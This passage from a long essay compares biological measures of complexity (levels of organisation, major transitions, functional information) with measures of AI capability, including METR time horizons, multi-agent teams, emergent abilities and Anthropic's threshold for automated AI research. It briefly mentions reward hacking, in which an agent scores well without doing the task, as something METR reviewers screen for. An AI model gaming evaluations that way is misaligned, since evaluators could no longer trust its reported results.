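But the number of levels is a poor guide to what an organism can do. A clam and a cat are at the same level, so counting levels cannot settle McShea's original comparison. An octopus is also at that level, one below a colony of bryozoans that stays in one place and filters food from the water. If the maximum number of levels has hardly risen since the early Phanerozoic, most of the differences between a mammal's behaviour and an early animal's evolved without any new level. Biologists who treat a new level as a major transition,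 a change in kind, need further evidence that it brought new abilities.

### Simpler cells in larger organisms

A new level also changes the ones below it. *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity* (McShea, 2002) predicted that cells lose internal parts as the group they belong to begins to feed, reproduce and defend itself as a whole. A paramecium, a free-living single cell, has to swim, catch food, digest it and pump out excess water. A muscle cell relies on the gut for digestion and the kidneys for water balance. Structures for those jobs would be useless inside the muscle cell, so selection should favour losing them.

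Cells inside bodies turned out to be simpler, as McShea's small sample had suggested in 2000. In *Three Trends in the History of Life*, McShea (2015) describes this loss of complexity alongside two increases, one in the number of levels and one in the number of kinds of part just below the level of the whole. An animal's cells therefore become more varied while each cell becomes simpler inside.

This can mislead anyone measuring capability. A biologist who judged an animal by the parts inside one of its cells would rank it below a paramecium, even though the animal as a whole performs the functions its cells have lost.

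### Task depth as a counterpart in AI

AI researchers have no established scale of levels, so any AI version of McShea's scale is an interpretation. One candidate is the depth of the tasks a system can complete. A large task contains smaller ones. For example, building a website means writing several components, and each component needs its own functions and tests. To finish the site, a system must complete these parts and make them work together.

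The time horizons published by METR, a research nonprofit, come close to measuring such layers, though METR does not count them directly. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than as one long task, because many people could share the work. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, since each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. McShea's scale similarly requires parts to be connected, so a heap of unconnected cells does not count as a multicellular individual.

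### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and an automatic way to score the result. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and the shortest take a person only seconds.

METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that there were typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. The professionals start each task without background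 knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

METR next gives the tasks to an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

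log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time for the task. A higher α means the agent does better at every task length, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.69. Each doubling of the task length halves the odds of success. The odds are even at four hours, two to one at two hours and four to one at one hour. Four to one is a success rate of 80%, so the agent's 80% horizon is one hour. The calculation does not include the time the agent itself takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

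The curve treats every human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

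### Current values and the limits of the tasks

METR published its first results in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks.

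The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long those tasks take humans. METR's January revision had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR noted in March that no task was longer than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was therefore more than twice the length of the longest task. The estimates also depended on the choice of curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the logistic curve, and reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

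In its progress report for February 2026, METR called the suite nearly saturated. By May, it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's main findings that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR has widened the range of the measure by adding much longer tasks, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates rather than the direct timings that tied the original measure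 to human work.

### Longer tasks or fewer errors

If task depth worked like McShea's levels, a model with a longer horizon would need to do something that a model with a shorter one could not. It might only need to make fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability q, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing is qⁿ, which falls to 50% when

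n = log 0.5 / log q.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has the same chance of finishing a task of about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish half the time, even though the second agent can't perform any new kind of step.

Large gains could arise in the same way. Going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week multiplies the horizon by 48. If the number of steps rises in proportion to human time, cutting the error rate from 1% to about 0.02% per step would produce the whole increase. Better checking could produce at least part of it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1% and a horizon of about 693 steps. An agent that erred on only 0.1% of steps would have the same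 horizon, although finding and repairing one's own errors is arguably a new ability and making fewer errors is not.

METR's results show that this model is too simple. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. If each task had a 50% chance of success and the attempts were independent, six successes in a row would occur on only one task in 64, and six failures would be equally rare. Some tasks must therefore have required things that GPT-5 could not reliably do, regardless of how long the tasks were.

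Mythos 5's failures also look like more than random slips. METR saw it misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks and focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. Making fewer errors on routine steps would not give an agent the better judgment it may need to overcome such failures.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

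Task depth therefore corresponds only loosely to biological levels. Long tasks contain nested parts, but METR's scale is continuous, and the results show no boundary like the one between a cell and a body.

### Teams of agents

A second candidate, also an interpretation, is closer to McShea's scale because it concerns how the system is put together. Developers can connect several agents so that one plans the work, others carry it out and another checks it. The team is then to its agents roughly what a colony is to its members. A team is little more than an aggregate if its agents answer separately and take a majority vote, but it is closer to an individual if they specialise and depend on one another.

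McShea's work on cells suggests judging how far this integration has gone by what the members have lost. Cells in a body lack parts that free-living cells need. Agents in a team usually run on the same general-purpose models that people use one at a time, and they lose nothing by joining. By this standard, most teams are more like a loose group of free-living cells than an organism.

Tools raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A model that can call a calculator needs to do less arithmetic itself, so that function has moved from the model to the larger system that includes both. An evaluator who tested the model without the calculator would underestimate that system, much as a biologist would underestimate an animal by examining one cell. METR tests each model together with a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and manages its steps, and chooses the scaffold using a separate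 small set of tasks.

### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team of agents may beat a single agent just because it does more computing. To separate the effect of organisation from that of extra computing, researchers give both the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with several kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. The models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5 families. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents consistently matched or outperformed the teams. Tran and Kiela also cite studies by Wang and colleagues (2024) and Han and colleagues (2025) with similar findings.

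Their explanation uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that an agent has read, and M the message it passes to a teammate. If the agent writes M using only C, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity provides about another. A message can lose a clue from the original text, but it cannot add one. This doesn't guarantee that a single agent will win, because the theorem concerns the information available and not how well a model uses it. A model that overlooks facts in a long document might do better with a teammate's short summary.

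Other comparisons suggest that a team's value depends on how good its members are. *PACE* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of agents with tools on six benchmarks. Teams helped less as the single agent's score rose, and once that score passed about 45%, they did worse than the single agent. If that threshold holds more widely, better models will make teams less useful on any given benchmark, and teams will help mainly on tasks that one agent usually fails.

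Interaction between agents often adds little, even when a team does well. *PACE* also reports that Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models in 5,500 runs and found that debate between agents often did the same as or worse than a simple majority vote on the same budget. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents that had to reach a consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as an agent that corrected its own answers, and were no more accurate. Coordination also deteriorated as they added agents. They compare this to the Ringelmann effect, in which each person pulls less hard on a rope as the group grows.

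These findings depend on how strictly the researchers matched the budgets. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens only on average, at about 4,800 per trial, and described no enforced limit on each run. Its own, stricter method counts everything any agent writes, including hidden reasoning and messages to teammates, and ends the run when the budget is gone. In Kim and colleagues' study, the single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a team with a central coordinator took 27.7. If the extra turns gave the teams more computing, the loose matching may have exaggerated their gains on hard tasks, but it would not explain their losses on easier ones.

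In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as runs with several agents. But the single-agent runs consisted largely of the most token-intensive type of task, so the averages do not compare the two arrangements on similar tasks.

### Which unit to measure

An evaluator who wants to track progress in models should give each model the same tools, organisation and budget. Otherwise an improvement in the surrounding software will look like an improvement in the model. An evaluator who wants to know what people could accomplish with a model should instead measure the most capable system they could build around it, and report the system's cost. On the evidence from equal budgets, that system will often be a single agent. Connecting ten agents adds a level of organisation whether or not the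 team can do anything new, so the number of levels is as poor a guide to capability in AI systems as it is in bryozoan colonies.

But a team's members can work at the same time, an advantage that a token budget does not capture. This helps most with work that splits easily into independent pieces, and METR excludes such work from its definition of a long task. Many projects that take people months also require collaboration, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. A time horizon may therefore understate what a team can accomplish, even if it measures the individual agent well.

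## Marking major transitions

Biologists who study major transitions look for the few changes that altered what could evolve afterwards, whereas a scale of levels treats each new level as one more step. The idea comes mostly from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight such changes, from the first cells to human language. If these are real breaks in the history of life, they might mark growth in capability better than a count of parts or levels does. AI researchers have looked for similar breaks in the abilities of language models, and some developers have written such breaks into their safety policies.

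### The list of 1995

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used two criteria for major transitions. A transition meets the individuality criterion when units that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside cells. A transition meets the information criterion when organisms begin to store or pass on information in a new way, as when DNA replaced RNA as the carrier of genes.

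Many of the eight events meet only one criterion. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, and Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper that shares its title with the book, both separate the events that created new individuals from those that did not:

| Transition | New individual built from smaller ones? |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to protocells, the first simple compartments | Yes |
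| Separate genes to chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA to DNA | No |
| Prokaryotes to eukaryotes | Yes |
| Asexual clones to sexual populations | No |
| Single cells to multicellular organisms | Yes |
| Solitary animals to colonies | Yes |
| Primate groups to human societies with language | No |

Szathmáry revised the list in 2015, in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*. He removed the origin of sex and added the origin of plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae and descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. He kept both criteria and argued that, though distinct, they are linked in practice. For example, all the cells in a body carry nearly the same genes, so a dividing liver cell must also pass on a record of which genes are switched on. Without that second kind of inheritance, cells could not specialise and the body could not work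 as a unit. Insect colonies similarly depend on signals and social learning.

West, Fisher and colleagues took a narrower view in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015), counting only events that produce a new individual. They divided each transition into two steps. Organisms first form a cooperative group, and the group then becomes an integrated whole whose members depend on one another and have almost no conflicts of interest. Many groups never reach the second step. When food runs out, the cells of some slime moulds gather into a stalk topped with spores, but these cells spend most of their lives feeding and dividing alone.

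### Whether the list describes one kind of event

David Queller and later critics objected that the 1995 list is a miscellany. The origin of DNA and the origin of language both changed how organisms pass on information, but they have little else in common. Saberi adds that "information" can mean genes, nerve signals or speech, and that selection favoured each for different reasons.

Okasha therefore defines a major transition as the evolution of a higher-level unit out of units that once lived independently. He prefers this definition because it avoids the vague idea of a change in how information is transmitted, and because it picks out a natural kind, which is a philosopher's term for a group of things that are objectively similar. He adds that it suits biologists who hope for a general theory of transitions, since such a theory needs a well-defined set of events to explain.

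Saberi defends the same definition because it is useful to biologists. New individuals tend to come with cooperation among their members and a division of labour, so a biologist who finds one of these features has reason to look for the others. He does not require sharp boundaries, because a group with only some of the features can still be usefully compared with the clear cases. The definition leaves out language, which he moves to a separate list of cognitive transitions. It also leaves out sex and the change from RNA to DNA, which may belong to a category that nobody has identified yet, or to none.

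Szathmáry's link between the two criteria only partly answers the critics. It gives biologists a good reason to study changes in inheritance when they explain how bodies and colonies arose. But it doesn't show that language belongs on the same list as the first multicellular organisms, if language did not produce a new individual. Saberi attributes a third position to O'Malley and Powell (2016), that the transitions are turning points with different causes and effects rather than members of a uniform category.

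Even the narrow list may not yield a very informative theory. Okasha accepts that some principles probably apply to every case. For instance, joining the group must have benefited the smaller units, and something must have kept them from exploiting one another. But these principles do not explain how the first protocells formed their compartments or what the compartments were made of. He leaves open whether a theory could cover all the transitions and still be detailed enough to answer such questions.

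Each definition also has a drawback for anyone measuring capability. The narrow one counts much the same events as McShea's scale of levels, so it too fails to distinguish a clam from a cat, since no new level of individual separates them. *The evolution of complex multicellularity in animals* makes a related criticism, that transitions theory lacks the concepts to explain how organs and organ systems evolved after bodies first appeared. The broad definition includes language, which greatly extended what people can do, but Okasha reports McShea and Simpson's (2011) complaint that it seems to admit any event an author considers important.

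### Transitions in cognition

Another approach is to keep a strict definition but apply it to nervous systems. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein define a cognitive transition as a change in computational architecture, meaning the way information flows through a nervous system, that makes new kinds of cognition possible. They identify five architectures:

| Architecture | Example | Flow of information |
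|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Signals spread through a net of nerves with no centre |
| Centralised | Flatworm | A brain gathers signals and coordinates the body |
| Recurrent | Insect | Signals also loop back to earlier stages |
| Laminated | Bird | Many loops work side by side in layers |
| Reflective | Human | The brain can also rearrange its own flow of information |

In a feed-forward system, signals travel in one direction from the senses to the muscles. If the system is recurrent, signals can also return to an earlier stage, which lets it retain what it has just processed and combine it with what comes next. Researchers can look for these loops by mapping the connections between nerve cells. According to Saberi, Barron and colleagues contrast the fruit fly, in which information circulates between two processing centres, with the nematode worm, whose nervous system is mostly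 feed-forward.

Selection could have favoured loops because they saved energy or made the system more robust. Barron and colleagues do not assume that it favoured a new architecture for the abilities it would eventually allow. Those abilities evolved later, and only in some of the lineages that had the architecture. An architecture therefore indicates what a lineage could evolve to do, not what any one animal can do now. Still, this list could separate McShea's cat from his clam, which has a few connected clusters of nerve cells but no brain.

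Other researchers divide the same history differently. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka also propose five transitions, but base them on types of learning. One is the step from limited to unlimited associative learning. According to Saberi's summary, an animal with limited associative learning can link a simple stimulus to a response, but cannot learn from a combination of sights and smells, or when the outcome is delayed. An animal with unlimited associative learning can do both. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* focuses on the earliest animals and finds three stages, in which the body's coordination is first collective, then specialised, then integrated.

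Saberi finds that the two lists of five roughly match, and considers them complementary because they describe the same history at different levels of abstraction. The match is some evidence that the breaks are real, but the number of transitions still depends on the researcher's starting definition, as the number of cell types does.

### Information flow in AI models

The individuality criterion has no clear counterpart in AI. A developer copies a model by copying its files, whether the model works alone or in a team. Models in a team cannot lose the ability to reproduce independently, because they never had it. Applying Barron and colleagues' idea to AI requires no stand-in for reproduction, because every AI model has an architecture through which information flows, and its developers know exactly what that architecture is. This is still an interpretation, because Barron and colleagues wrote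 about animals.

Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which passes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A model that must answer immediately therefore has a fixed number of steps to work out the answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, it takes its own output as new input, which creates a loop.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024), examines what this loop adds. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are correct, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve some simple problems when the input is long enough, such as following a ball hidden under one of five cups through any number of swaps. A transformer can solve problems of this kind if it can write a number of intermediate steps proportional to the input's length. A few extra steps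 add very little. Writing out steps can thus make a new kind of computation possible, not just reduce errors in an old one.

The comparison with the insect brain is imperfect because the loop runs through written text rather than connections inside the network, and the same trained network can work with or without it. An evaluator would find a large change of architecture only by examining the network together with the text it generates. The change also took effect gradually. In 2022 researchers popularised prompts that asked for intermediate steps, and in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

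### Sudden gains in ability

Most AI researchers who looked for breaks examined test scores, not architecture. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at about that size.

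*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% appeared under two rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly with model size. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

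A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a test asks for answers of ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. Six successive models might then score as follows:

| Model | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
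| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 90.4% |

The share of correct digits rises by nine or ten points from each model to the next, while the share of correct answers barely moves at first and then jumps by more than 55 points between the last two models. A short test exaggerates this apparent jump. With 100 questions, model A has about a 90% chance of getting none right, and model B about a 55% chance, so a tester could easily conclude that neither had made any progress.

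The strict rule is still valid, since a bank can't use an account number with one wrong digit. For many purposes, model F is far more useful than model E. But the jump in the strict score isn't evidence that model F works in a new way. Wei and colleagues had recognised that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, and they found that smaller models were already improving on a more sensitive measure. They noted in the same paper that this doesn't explain why the strict score jumps where it does.

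*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) suggests that neither side was entirely right. It examined existing data on how test performance changes with model size and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. A smoother scoring rule is therefore not always enough to make progress predictable.

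Luck in training may explain some of the jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues, in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained many copies of the same small models, changing only the random numbers used to start training. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the chance of learning it rose steadily with model size. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady rise. Developers usually train their largest models only once, so they may be unable to tell whether a jump came from size or luck.

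Some abrupt changes are real but still follow regular patterns. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues studied how small transformers learn to concentrate on the few relevant pieces of a long input. The ability appeared suddenly during training, but its timing followed simple mathematical laws, and repeating some training examples made it appear sooner. Michaud's theory of quanta likewise predicts many small jumps that add up to a smooth average.

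Evidence from the largest models in 2026 is harder to interpret. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap" in cybersecurity skills, including finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. This leap was measured between one model and its predecessors, so it doesn't show whether the underlying skills had grown gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that risks from misaligned models are low, but lists as one limitation of that argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

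### A threshold for automated AI research

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks listing capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. These capability thresholds are transitions that a developer defines in advance. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The policy covers several fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, including AI research.

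Anthropic has changed the definition for AI research several times. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company set two thresholds in March 2025, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 it adopted the single standard of compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Some readers took this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in the combined capabilities of AI systems. The two could differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

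Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

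Tests of individual abilities cannot settle whether either condition is met. The April system card says that Mythos Preview had saturated many of the most objective tests, so Anthropic relied on trends in performance and on staff reports about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-assisted research. It held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. In September, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 and again found that the threshold had not been crossed, because it had not seen a sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

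Outside reviewers have questioned these judgments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found inadequate support for its conclusion on automated research. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

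Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

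The threshold's exact wording matters because the estimates are so close to it. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5.1 suggests that AI must account for the whole doubling, in which case 1.8 falls short. That factor may be enough if the doubling need only be plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) when the company then decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross it.

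### Thresholds and biological transitions

Anthropic's threshold marks a change in the speed of progress, whereas West and colleagues identify a transition in individuality by a change in how living things are organised, such as cells that can no longer reproduce alone. Setting the threshold at twice the former pace is a convention, because nothing in particular happens at that pace that doesn't happen at 1.9 times. Biology has borderline cases too, but a biologist can describe which features of an individual a half-integrated colony lacks.

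The closest biological parallel is Barron and colleagues' view that a transition changes what can evolve next. An AI system that did most of the work of designing its successors would change how new capabilities arise, whatever its own test scores. However, a doubled pace is only indirect evidence of such a change. Anthropic's earlier threshold, full automation of entry-level research, described the change more directly, as does its comparison of Mythos 5.1 with senior researchers.

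The information criterion is harder to apply. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on text that other models generated, so one AI model can already pass information to another. This could count as a new form of inheritance or as just one more source of training data. Okasha dropped the criterion from biology because of this kind of vagueness.

Thresholds also differ from biological transitions in their purpose. Biologists classify transitions to explain the past, and a mistake leaves them with a wrong explanation. METR calls Anthropic's standard an early warning threshold, and a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. A developer therefore has reason to declare a threshold crossed while the evidence is still uncertain. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic writes the definition, holds most of the evidence and decides whether the threshold has been crossed.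 METR had unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

### Recognising a transition as it happens

Biologists can recognise one part of a transition without waiting, by separating the members of a living colony and seeing whether any of them reproduce alone. But they cannot yet tell whether the new kind of individual will matter. An observer of the first cell to take in the ancestor of mitochondria would have seen a partnership between two microbes, with no sign that all animals and plants would descend from it.

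A partly integrated group is not necessarily on its way to becoming an individual. Okasha notes Stephen Stearns's suggestion that humans may have stalled partway through a transition from individuals to groups, but he also points out that intermediate degrees of cooperation may be stable and need not lead to anything further. Multicellular life is thought to have arisen at least 16 times, while most lineages of prokaryotes have never made such a transition. Partly for this reason, some biologists define a transition only by the new individual, not by the later consequences.

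Architectural changes in AI can also be identified before their consequences are known. OpenAI knew how it had trained o1 when it released the model, and Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that intermediate steps could extend what a transformer can compute, but neither fact was enough to predict how many useful abilities would follow. A jump in a test score gives even less warning, because it appears only once the more capable model exists. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's tests for biological weapons would catch a step change in advance.

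A threshold based on speed is the hardest to recognise in time. Suppose a capability index has been rising by one point a month, and individual models usually fall within three points of the trend. If the pace doubles, the index will be only three points above the old trend after three months, which ordinary variation could explain. After a year the gap will be 12 points. Researchers must then find out how much of it came from AI rather than from computing power or new staff. Anthropic acknowledged in its April system card that evidence from trends is "highly noisy and backward-looking". METR's judgment that the July models may have crossed the threshold came almost four months after the date it concerned.

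Anthropic's July definition reduces this delay by allowing the company to act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has already observed. But such expectations depend on judgment, and Anthropic, METR and Cotra reached different conclusions from overlapping evidence.

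## Measuring function directly

Counting parts, levels or transitions helps measure capability only if the count rises as systems become able to do more. Some researchers avoid that assumption by starting from function. They choose something a system does, measure how well the system does it, and ask how many of the system's other possible forms would do it equally well.

### Functional information

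The biologist Jack Szostak introduced a direct measure of function, called functional information, in 2003. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) applied it to strings of letters, computer programs and RNA, a molecule similar to DNA.

To calculate it, a researcher must specify a set of possible configurations, a function x and a degree of function Eₓ. The configurations might be all RNA strands of a certain length, the function binding to a particular molecule, and the degree the strength of the bond. If F(Eₓ) is the fraction of configurations that perform the function at least to that degree, the functional information is

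I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

If one configuration in 1,024 performs well enough, the result is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A stricter standard that only one in 2,048 meets gives 11 bits, and the result rises by one bit each time the fraction halves. A standard that every configuration meets gives zero. If no configuration can perform the function, the measure is undefined.

Hazen and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten letters. They guessed that around 1,000 of these, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring the fire brigade quickly to roughly the right place. That gives about 37 bits, though they report 36 in the chapter. Many more strings, such as FIREHELPME, would get a weaker response, so this lower degree of function has fewer bits.

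Functional information can distinguish cases that measures of structure cannot. Hazen and colleagues point out that an animal that has just died still has its genome and complex anatomy but no longer behaves. The measure also allows for degrees, which McShea wanted when he compared a bear's climbing with a squirrel's. If fewer possible bodies could climb as well as a squirrel than as well as a bear, the squirrel's climbing would have more functional information.

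Bits measure rarity on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. They may not measure capability on such a scale, because how rare a performance is does not determine how useful it is.

### Random programs and random RNA

The calculation requires measuring how well every possible configuration performs the function, or at least a fair sample of them. Hazen and colleagues took such a sample in Avida, a software platform whose "organisms" are small programs. They generated ten million programs at random from a set of 26 instructions. About one program in 1,000 could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, which gives roughly 10 bits of functional information. No program with four or fewer instructions could perform any.

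They then measured how many times each program carried out one operation. Functional information mostly rose smoothly with this number, but it jumped in places. In programs of 300 instructions, for example, it always jumped between 48 and 49 executions and again between 58 and 59. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the programs use several unrelated methods, each with its own maximum number of executions. If so, one of the methods would no longer work above 48 executions, and the fraction of successful programs would fall abruptly. They could not tell whether such jumps are general or peculiar to Avida.

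For RNA, they used experiments by Carothers and colleagues (2004), who searched random strands for ones that bind to GTP, a small molecule found in cells. The strands that bound GTP fell into 11 classes with different sequences and shapes. Binding ten times as strongly took about 10 more bits, which means that strands that could do so were about 1,000 times rarer.

A sample of ten million programs will usually contain no performance rarer than one in ten million, or about 23 bits. RNA experiments can start with as many as 10¹⁶ strands, which extends the range of sampling to about 53 bits, but nobody can measure every strand separately. The possible configurations of a whole animal far outnumber either sample, and most would not live long enough for anyone to test.

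### A proposed law

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a law of nature that functional information will increase in any system whose many possible configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues apply the law to stars and minerals as well as to life by counting stability as a function. For example, there were about 20 kinds of mineral among the oldest in the universe, whereas mineralogists have described more than 5,900 kinds on Earth.

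Part of the law follows almost directly from the definition. If selection keeps the configurations that perform a function best, the survivors perform it better, and fewer possible configurations perform it that well. The more ambitious part is that selection keeps finding new functions, so total functional information keeps rising. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet calculate functional information for most complex evolving systems, so nobody can check this part by measurement.

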